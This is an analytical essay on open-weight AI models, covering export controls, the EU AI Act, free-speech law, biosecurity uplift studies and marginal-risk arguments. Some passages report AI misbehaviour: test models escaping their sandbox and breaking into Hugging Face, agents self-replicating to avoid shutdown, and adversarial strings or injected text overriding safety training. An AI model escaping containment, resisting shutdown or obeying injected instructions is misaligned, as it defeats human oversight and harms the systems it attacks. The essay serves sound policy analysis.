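The draft also does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. This clearly protects K3's existing weights, but it is unclear whether the draft would cover a new model, which is secret until the developer uploads it. The ministry promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests some developers might need permission before a first release. If so, the effect on open-weight models would depend on how quickly the ministry answers and how often it refuses.

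Exporters have had to register certain transfers of technology abroad since 16 October, although the final catalogue had not been published by then. The ministry's consultation on the rest closed on 15 November, and the terms described here are from the draft.

The registration rule has not stopped leading Chinese models from coming out. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the rule took effect, by the date it had promised.

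China could still do more than any other government to reduce the supply of strong open-weight models. Most of the highest-ranked ones come from Chinese companies, whose offices and staff are mostly within Beijing's reach. But China would have to act before each release, because banning exports of K3 now would not remove copies already downloaded abroad.

### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates models offered in Europe, wherever they were trained. The developer of a general-purpose model must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the model. The developer must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

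Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties but not from the copyright policy or the summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use, restricts companies above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial agreement for some uses. Qwen3.8-27B, under the Apache 2.0 licence, should qualify. Llama's 700-million-user limit and K3's conditions for companies that sell access should rule those models out.

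The exemption also ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. A model of K3's design would reach that level after training on about 16 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than Alibaba used for Qwen2.5. The developer must then reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure and test it, including with simulated attacks. The developer can argue that the model is safe enough to be exempt from these duties, but publishing the weights is not sufficient grounds for an exemption.

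This distinction is reasonable. Publishing a model can replace some of the paperwork, because outsiders can examine the model, but it doesn't reduce the risk that someone will use the model to attack a hospital's computers. The Act's preamble also says that it may be harder to make a model comply after an open release, so it encourages developers to contact the Commission early.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

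These powers apply to the company that provides the model. The Commission could tell Moonshot to remove K3 from its download page and stop offering it in Europe. It could not make Moonshot recover a copy already saved on someone's drive in Lyon, because Moonshot does not know that copy exists. The Act's duties for professional users do not apply to a person who runs the model at home for private purposes.

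Someone who alters the model will usually not be covered by the rules for developers either. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally counts as the provider of a new model only if the changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original, or over 3 × 10^24 operations for a model trained with 10^25. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this. The person who removes them may break other laws, such as those against hacking, but would not have to test the altered model or report incidents.

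The Act therefore mostly affects companies that want European customers, and mostly before they release a model. A developer could also exclude Europeans through its licence, as Meta did for some uses of Llama 4, but Europeans could still get a copy elsewhere.

| Measure | Publishing weights | Use through an API | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US control on weights, ECCN 4E091 | Exempt | Not covered | Never enforced; repealed 19 November 2026 |
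| China's draft catalogue | Exempt if already public; simplified licensing for open-source exports | Excluded | Consultation closed 15 November 2026; registration required |
| EU AI Act | Fewer duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | Covered | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| US rule on remote access to chips | Not covered | Not covered, though the developer may need a licensed data centre | In effect since 19 November 2026 |

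### Why chips are easier to control

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious is the supply of advanced chips. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, needs a lot of electricity and must physically cross a border. A few companies design the leading chips, and most production depends on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Customs officers can keep chips from a buyer by seizing the shipment, but if a government deletes a model file, the owner may have another copy.

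The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to the Reuters report on China's draft, these controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies have found ways around them. In November 2026 Reuters also reported delayed releases at Z.ai and Moonshot, as one would expect if developers lacked computing power. Delays can have other causes, such as poor test results, so these are better evidence that chips matter than of how much the controls have slowed developers.

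The largest gap in the controls was that a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent them in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. In earlier advisory opinions, BIS had treated neither remote computing power nor hosted software as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the November rule narrows this position considerably but does not entirely reverse it.

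The new rule does this by attaching the licence requirement to the chips. A company needs a licence to send them to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a lot of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of such companies. An operator that starts serving such a customer after receiving the chips needs a licence at that point. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on physical shipments.

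BIS sets the limit in terms of total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. The limit is 12 million TPP for one data centre or a group of linked ones. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, each with a TPP of about 15,800.

That limit is low for training but more generous for running a finished model. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The same chips could hold about 36 copies of K3, or serve about 870,000 occasional chatbot users if each chip served as many users as one of OpenAI's does. Without a licence, a Chinese developer could therefore still run a modest service from a foreign data centre, but could not train a leading model there.

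Data centres that already provided more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal are contestable. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies that report their shipments are exempt from this requirement.

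The United States has sometimes loosened its controls on chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China and Macau. Miller & Chevalier report that exporters must meet conditions on security, testing and production. Any chip that BIS approves can be used to train models whose weights may then be published.

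Chip controls also affect open-weight models only indirectly. They can delay the next Kimi by making it harder for Moonshot to train, and they can limit how many customers Moonshot serves from abroad. They do not prevent a Malaysian company from running K3 for its own customers, because the November rule covers who gets the computing power, not which model runs on it. Developers will also need fewer chips to train an equally good model as they find ways to do it with fewer operations.

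### May the United States forbid publication at all?

An American law against publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The challenger would probably rely on 1990s court cases about encryption. At the time, the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes, and posting it online could count as an export because foreigners could download it.

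Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it with an explanatory paper. The government told him he needed a licence, and he sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing system gave officials too much freedom to block publication in advance. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the court never issued a final decision.

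In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor, had wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The court did not decide whether the export rules were unconstitutional, and sent the case back to a lower court because the government had just changed the rules.

Supporters of a right to publish weights can argue that weights are also information. Researchers study them to find out how a model works, and publishing them lets other people check a developer's claims. It doesn't matter that most people can't read weights, since the same is true of source code and sheet music. First Amendment protection also doesn't depend on originality, unlike copyright. The government can't freely ban someone from publishing a list of facts, even if the list is too unoriginal for copyright.

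The reply is that a programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but nobody can learn much by reading 2.8 trillion numbers. Weights look more like object code, the form of a program that computers run, and the *Bernstein* panel expressly left open whether object code is protected speech. An automated procedure also sets the numbers, so it is hard to say what idea the developer expresses through them. People download K3 mainly to use it, so on this view a ban on publishing weights resembles a ban on distributing a machine.

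The government could win even if weights are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Courts allow such laws if they serve an important interest and do not restrict much more speech than they need to. The test is demanding, but the government has a reasonable chance of passing it.

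Much would then depend on the model. Preventing biological attacks is clearly an important interest. The government would have a strong case for banning a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon if nothing similar was available. If it banned a model no more dangerous than K3, the developer could argue that the ban would restrict speech without protecting anyone, because Americans can already download K3. A court would in effect have to assess marginal risk, or how much danger the model adds to what is already available.

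In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later because a newspaper had printed much of the same information. A foreign developer may similarly undercut restrictions on an open-weight model by releasing a comparable one within months.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film banned, and prove there that the ban was justified. A licensing law for weights could set a deadline of a few weeks and require the government to show evidence to a judge. Lutnick's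 June letter included no such protections, though it restricted access to a hosted model, and providing that access is harder to describe as publication than releasing weights is.

Vagle's approach seems sensible because Congress would not have to guess how the courts will rule, but it would make a law slower and more expensive to apply. These drawbacks are easier to accept for weights than for hosted models, since a developer can wait a few weeks to publish weights but nobody can undo their publication.

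### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a general ban on publishing weights. The 2026 bills that would let the government shut down or block unsafe models focus mainly on stopping developers from offering them. Using that power before a release could keep the weights secret, while using it afterwards would close the download page and American hosting services. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

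Other proposals single out Chinese models. The narrowest would stop only the government from using them. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would generally bar federal agencies from using AI developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Such a ban is fairly easy to enforce, because agencies keep records of what they buy and have to follow orders. It also raises few free-speech problems, since the government is free to choose its own software.

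In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader law, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would ban the import of AI technology developed in China. Critics pointed out that downloading DeepSeek's weights could count as an import. The bill relies on the penalties in US export control law, which include up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations.

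A ban on downloading Chinese model weights could be challenged under the First Amendment. A Chinese company abroad has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive foreign publications. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The precedent helps opponents of a ban but doesn't settle the question, because weights are much less obviously speech than a political magazine is.

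The president might try to act without Congress, using emergency powers over foreign trade. These powers do not cover "informational materials", an exception that helped TikTok defeat an attempted ban in 2020. No court has decided whether the exception includes model weights.

The government used the same emergency law in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States or updating copies already there. It did not penalise people who kept using the software, and did not need to, because antivirus software, unlike K3, soon becomes useless without updates.

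A ban on Chinese models would still affect many Americans. Cloud companies would stop hosting Kimi and Qwen, and businesses with lawyers would stop using them. The best remaining open-weight model would be Amazon's Ergo, which would set law-abiding users of open-weight models back about three months, going by Raschka's index in early December. People willing to break the law could keep the copies they have and download new ones from hosts abroad.

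## Would giving everyone a copy be uncontrollable?

Giving everyone a copy would be uncontrollable in the sense that nobody could recall the copies or keep safeguards on them. Whether this would end in disaster depends on how much a copy would help someone who wants to kill a great many people, and on how well everyone else could defend themselves. There is little sign that today's downloadable models are that dangerous, but the best evidence comes from trials of models now well over a year old.

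### The argument in five premises

1. Nobody can recall a copy once other people have it.
2. Anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards.
3. Among billions of holders, some will want to do enormous harm.
4. The model gives those people a realistic chance of succeeding.
5. Defences can't improve fast enough to stop them.

If all five claims are true, giving everyone a copy would sooner or later cause a catastrophe that no company or government could prevent. The first is true of any published model. The second is true of nearly all of them, although filtering the training data offers some resistance. Most of the dispute is about the other three.

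The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). The paper is mainly about publishing code and research. Bostrom expected modest increases in openness to do some good in the short and medium term, but worried that, in the long term, a future technology might make attack much cheaper than defence. An example is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. The more independent groups can make one, the more likely it is that somebody releases it, whether by accident, in a war or in a blackmail attempt.

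*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), also by Bostrom, describes a hypothetical world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Nearly everybody would never make one, but in a large enough population a few people would make and use one out of hatred, delusion or even curiosity. Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". The threat of punishment would not stop them, so Bostrom thinks such a world could survive only with extremely effective policing. In one version, everybody wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors all day.

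Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology exists. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance to fix it.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues raised the same worry about publishing model weights. They thought openness had done far more good than harm in most software and AI development, and that the models of 2023 were probably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But they expected some models in the near future to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

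### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the third and fourth premises work together. Suppose that one person in a million would use a capable model to try to kill at least a million people. Bostrom thinks it plausible that the apocalyptic residual is larger than that. Among eight billion people, this gives 8,000 would-be attackers. Suppose also that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in any one year. The expected number of successful attacks is 8,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.8 a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

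1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^8,000 ≈ 55%

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Would-be attackers | Expected attacks per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 8,000 | 0.8 | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| Half as many attackers | 4,000 | 0.4 | 33% | 98% |
| Materials and skill make success 100 times rarer | 8,000 | 0.008 | 0.8% | 8% |
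| Only 2.5 million people have a copy | 2.5 | 0.00025 | 0.025% | 0.25% |

The third row matters most, because a model supplies information and advice but not a laboratory, ingredients or manual skill. If those are hard to get, the risk of a million deaths falls from near certainty within a decade to about 8%, which is still very high.

The last row uses the number of copies of Kimi K3 that the world's AI chips could hold at the end of 2026. It understates the risk, because one copy can serve many users and people planning an attack would try harder than most to get access. But it shows that the argument depends on how many people can run the model, not only on how many have the file.

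The calculation also gives every attacker the same chance, which is unrealistic. If 7,990 of the 8,000 had no chance and the other ten had an 8% chance each, the expected number of attacks would still be 0.8. The risk would then come from a few skilled people, so the help a model gives experts would matter much more than the help it gives beginners.

No private person or group has killed a million people in a single attack in the past 50 years. If such attacks happened at random at an average rate of 0.06 a year, the chance of going 50 years without one would be only 5%, so the true rate was probably lower. To raise it to 0.8 a year, a model would have to make success at least 13 times as likely. The past is an imperfect guide, since biotechnology is much cheaper than it was 50 years ago, but 13 is a useful number to compare with researchers' measurements.

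### How much do models help with biology?

Researchers call this kind of help "uplift", meaning how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The providers' safety filters were off, so in this respect the models resembled downloaded ones.

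The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

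The AI group did somewhat better at individual steps. For example, 68.8% of them grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The models were much less helpful with assembling DNA, where they often gave participants incorrect sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

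This is far below 13, but gains at separate steps can multiply. If a project has five independent steps and a model makes each one 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project becomes 5.4 times as likely to succeed (1.4^5). At the top of the range, it would be over 100 times as likely. The trial showed no such effect on the three central tasks, but only nine people completed them, so an effect could easily have gone undetected. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence about small changes in a very small chance of success.

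The same generation of models helped much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult questions and design problems from eight sets of biology tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did even better alone than with the beginners, who didn't always know how to use them well.

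Most earlier trials were too small to support firm conclusions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compares them. Anthropic found no significant uplift among 30 experts in 2024, or in a laboratory test with eight people in 2025. In another Anthropic trial, Claude Opus 4 improved scores 2.53-fold and the smaller Sonnet 4 improved them 1.70-fold. Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe Anthropic's trials as tests of plans for acquiring biological weapons, and note that the results contributed to the company's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

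A lack of practical skill may explain the gap between planning and laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, notes that untrained people usually lack skill rather than knowledge. For example, a model can explain how to keep a cell culture free of contamination, but the person still needs the skill to do it.

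These results may not last. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so anyone can now download a model that does at least as well on general tests as the models in both large trials. Closed models have also improved, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that current ones can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. AI agents have also beaten the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders.

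Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that agents let more people use specialised biological design software, but also let experts test far more designs than before. Neither large trial measured how much a model helps a trained biologist. If most of the risk comes from a few skilled attackers, this is the most important gap in the evidence.

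### Marginal risk

The main reply to the argument is that a model's danger matters only so far as it adds to what people can already do. If a library book contains the same information, publishing the model changes little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this added danger marginal risk and set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources.
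2. Establish how great the risk is without open-weight models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. They concluded that these studies did not by themselves show an increased risk from open-weight models, not that the studies were wrong. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish such models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, but the framework does not always favour release.

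Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. In the first, attackers use a model to find flaws in software. Attackers had already been doing this with automated tools for years, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open-weight models. They judged the marginal risk to be low.

In the second case, people use image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made this possible, but open-weight models made it far easier, and users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person. Closed image generators can block such requests, while open ones run on a phone or laptop without any filter. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. They thought it was too late to stop the models from spreading, and recommended acting against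 the pictures and the model versions made specifically to produce them.

This is the clearest documented case of a harm that fits the five premises. Anyone could have a copy, some people wanted to misuse it, the model made them likely to succeed, and defences did not keep up. The harm to victims is serious, but each misuse affects one or a few people. For the argument about catastrophe to hold, a model would have to help as much with something much more destructive.

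No known misuse of open-weight models comes close to that. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that widespread catastrophic misuse had not yet happened. As an example of lesser misuse, they cited the reported use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the models' licence forbids. They warned against treating the lack of a catastrophe as evidence of safety. They are right about future models, but the lack of a catastrophe is some evidence that the models people have had for years are safe. The record is also incomplete, because nobody monitors private copies. The attack on about 30 organisations in 2025 was discovered because the attackers were using a hosted model, Claude.

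### Does marginal risk still favour release?

This argument supports releasing a model that is no more dangerous than the ones those people can already download. It is a much weaker defence of releasing the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability, and the abilities of open-weight models have been rising quickly. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025, no model in the comparison could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. In July 2026 Kimi K3 completed one, although the two tests used different networks. About three months later, K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws. The 2024 judgement that open-weight models add little to the risk of hacking therefore needs rechecking, because Kapoor and colleagues said it assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models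 improved.

The answer also depends on what a new release is compared with. If hosted models give anyone the same dangerous help, publishing equally capable weights adds little risk. This argument was reasonable in mid-2025, because almost 90% of the participants given AI in the trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Hosted models have become stricter since then, so releasing an equally capable model without restrictions now adds more risk than it did then.

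A comparison made on the day of release can also become outdated, because users keep improving the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore proposes repeating the assessment after certain changes, and reserves the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones. Governments and hospitals can learn from a repeat assessment what to prepare for, but it comes too late to stop the release.

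Developers tend to publish figures that are little help in judging marginal risk. Reflection AI, a US company, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) highlights that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. This figure is useful to a business that runs the model as released. But someone planning an attack would use an altered copy, and a refusal rate doesn't show what that copy could do. The company also tested the model's abilities in areas such as biological weapons and hacking, and had outside firms test it before release.

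Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits, and it cannot account for unforeseen dangers, which are a particular problem when the decision is irreversible.

Under this framework, the risk of giving everyone a copy depends heavily on the model. Giving everyone K3 would add little to the risk of a determined attack, because a determined attacker can already get it. Most new recipients would be people who had never looked for it. Giving everyone the weights of Claude Mythos 5.2 would remove the vetting and filters that now keep most people from using its hacking ability, which no open-weight model matches.

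### Can defenders keep up?

Everyone who could use a copy to attack could also use it to defend, and far more people want to be safe than want to cause a catastrophe. Whether this is enough depends on how easily defenders can repair the weakness an attacker uses. Seger and colleagues take five considerations from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe: whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway, whether each side can use it, how many people will help look for a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

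Ordinary software does well on these tests. Attackers often find flaws on their own, and a developer who learns of a flaw can usually fix it completely and send out the fix automatically. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publishing highly capable AI models would favour attackers more than publishing software does. Flaws in a model are hard to fix, and users may not want a fix that stops the model from doing something they like.

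But in a cyberattack, the flaw to fix is usually in the target, not in the AI model. If K3 helps someone find a flaw in a web browser, the browser's developer can fix it for most users within days, and can use K3 to look for it first. Defenders are therefore better placed against hacking than Seger and colleagues' general conclusion suggests. Old hospital equipment and cheap internet routers are harder to protect because many of them never receive updates.

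Defenders also benefit if they get a capable model first. This is an example of what Bostrom (2019) calls differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In cybersecurity, open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones, which gives defenders with access to the closed models some time to find and repair flaws. Giving everyone the best model on the same day would remove this head start.

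Restrictions can hurt defenders too. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. None of the attacking models was open-weight. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but the commercial models available to its defenders restricted the kind of security work they needed to do. The firm concludes that limits on hosted models mostly constrain people who obey them.

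That is a good argument for giving defenders better access, but it doesn't show that everyone needs a copy. Verified security teams can now apply for models with fewer restrictions. A team responding to an attack may not have time to wait for approval, but it can immediately use a model it has already downloaded.

Biology is much less favourable to defenders. A vaccine takes months or years to develop, test, manufacture and give to billions of people, while a contagious virus spreads by itself. AI may speed up vaccine design, but it can't speed up manufacturing and vaccination as much. The best defences are therefore physical ones that work no matter who has which model. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own DNA synthesis machine. These measures would help, but they have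 to be thorough, especially now that AI agents can outperform experts at evading the checks on DNA orders.

The fifth premise therefore looks weak for much of cybersecurity and fairly strong for biology. But the fourth premise is still in doubt for biology, because laboratory work remains difficult.

### Anthropic's position

On 27 July 2026, shortly after Kimi K3's launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement on open-weight models. Anthropic had not signed the industry letter against restricting them. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including David Sacks accused the company of using safety to protect its business.

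Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. Publishing weights has little to do with this, since the most dangerous model might be one a government trains in secret.

The second fear was that models would be misused for cyberattacks and biological attacks, or would not behave as their developers intend. Here Amodei thought open-weight models might well be riskier than closed ones. But stopping American businesses from using them would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning such attacks.

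Amodei proposed three measures instead: stricter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model behaves as intended. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The system would have to be global and include China. Amodei thought this was possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

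Amodei agreed with the industry letter that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. But Amodei disputed its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Amodei gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting people would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Amodei wanted tests to settle the question.

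Testing open-weight and closed models by the same standard would be much harder on open-weight developers, even if the rule seems sensible and nobody intended that effect. An open-weight model would have to pass without its safeguards, after testers had tried to retrain it for harm, since an attacker could do the same, while a closed model could pass with its filters on. Amodei did not specify what should happen to a model that fails. If its developer may not publish the weights, the rule would effectively ban the most dangerous open-weight models, though not open-weight models in general.

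Mishcon de Reya considers the position defensible and the exemption for smaller developers a real answer to the charge of self-interest, but notes that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small team. The firm thinks AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. It also argues that closed weights only delay the spread of dangerous abilities, which still happens through theft and independent development. The delay is still valuable if people use it to prepare, for example by repairing software or stockpiling protective equipment.

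### AI agents that nobody can switch off

Besides misuse by people, another worry is the model itself when it runs as an agent. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, without a person approving each step. A provider can stop an agent that runs on its server, but only the owner of the machine can stop one that runs from a private copy.

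In most cases, if an agent on somebody's computer does something harmful, such as deleting files, the computer's owner can stop it by turning the computer off. If the owner wants the agent to continue, for instance because it is defrauding people on the owner's behalf, the police have to find the machine. That can be difficult, but they face the same problem with other online crime.

The harder case is an agent that copies itself to other machines and keeps running after its owner shuts down the original. It might do this because someone told it to, or because being shut down would prevent it from completing its task. Seger and colleagues include this among the possible extreme risks, but call it more speculative than the others. The agent would need to break into computers or pay to rent them, and keep avoiding detection.

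The size of the best models makes it difficult for an agent to copy itself today. An agent based on K3 would have to transfer a file of about 1.56 terabytes and find another 20 or so H100s that nobody was using. The owner of such a cluster would probably notice. Smaller models are easier to copy. Beam has about 501 billion weights, which take up 250 gigabytes at 4 bits each and fit on four H100s. A model that runs on a laptop could hide almost anywhere, but it would also be much worse at hacking and at avoiding detection. The worry will become more serious as small models improve and more people own powerful hardware.

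OpenAI's test in July showed that agents can already break out of a controlled environment and into another organisation's systems. According to Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI did not identify the problem for around ten days. The agents depended on a model running on OpenAI's servers, so the company could stop them once it knew. If they had run on a private copy, no outside company could have stopped them that way.

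Bostrom pointed out in 2017 that AIs made from the same template might all have the same flaw. He was answering the hope that if everyone has an AI, the well-behaved ones will keep the others in check. Giving everyone a copy of one model would be the extreme case of a shared template. An attacker could use their own copy to search in private for a piece of text that made the model obey them, then put that text in emails or on web pages that other people's agents would read. Seger and colleagues describe an early example from 2023, in which researchers used open-weight models to find strings of characters that overrode safety training. Some of the strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

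A company hosting a model could block such an attack for all its users at once. A private copy, and any email, files and bank accounts its owner had let it use, would remain open to the attacker until the owner installed a fix.

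## What is the case against leaving advanced models in few hands?

If a few companies hold the most capable models, they and their governments decide what everyone else can do with AI. Publishing a model's weights weakens that control, because users can change provider or run the model themselves, and nobody can take the weights back. But publishing weights spreads power much less while a few companies own most of the chips.

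### OpenAI's founding idea

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that wanted to prevent this kind of concentration. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the slightly more cautious original wording, "as is possible safely", but OpenAI's page no longer includes the word "safely".

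The journalist Steven Levy asked the co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together keep the bad ones in check, and he expected many AIs to stop "the occasional bad actors" in the same way. He worried more about a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

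Scott Alexander objected within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He worried less about a villain than about a careless developer, "Dr. Amoral", who skips the years of safety testing that "Dr. Good" thinks necessary. If Dr. Good publishes unfinished work, Dr. Amoral can download it and finish first, so the most careless developer determines how fast AI is built. Alexander accepted that Altman's idea made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. But if AI went from toy to superhuman within weeks, there would be almost no time when everyone had an AI of similar strength. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, another early criticism, added that sharing results would create more close competitors, some of them less committed to safety.

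OpenAI's founders privately accepted part of this. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, answered Alexander's essay in an email that Willison (2024) quotes. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was good for recruitment in the meantime. When OpenAI had 60 staff, it already promised on its mission page to distribute the benefits of advanced AI rather than the AI itself. By 2020 the company was selling access to GPT-3 and keeping the weights private.

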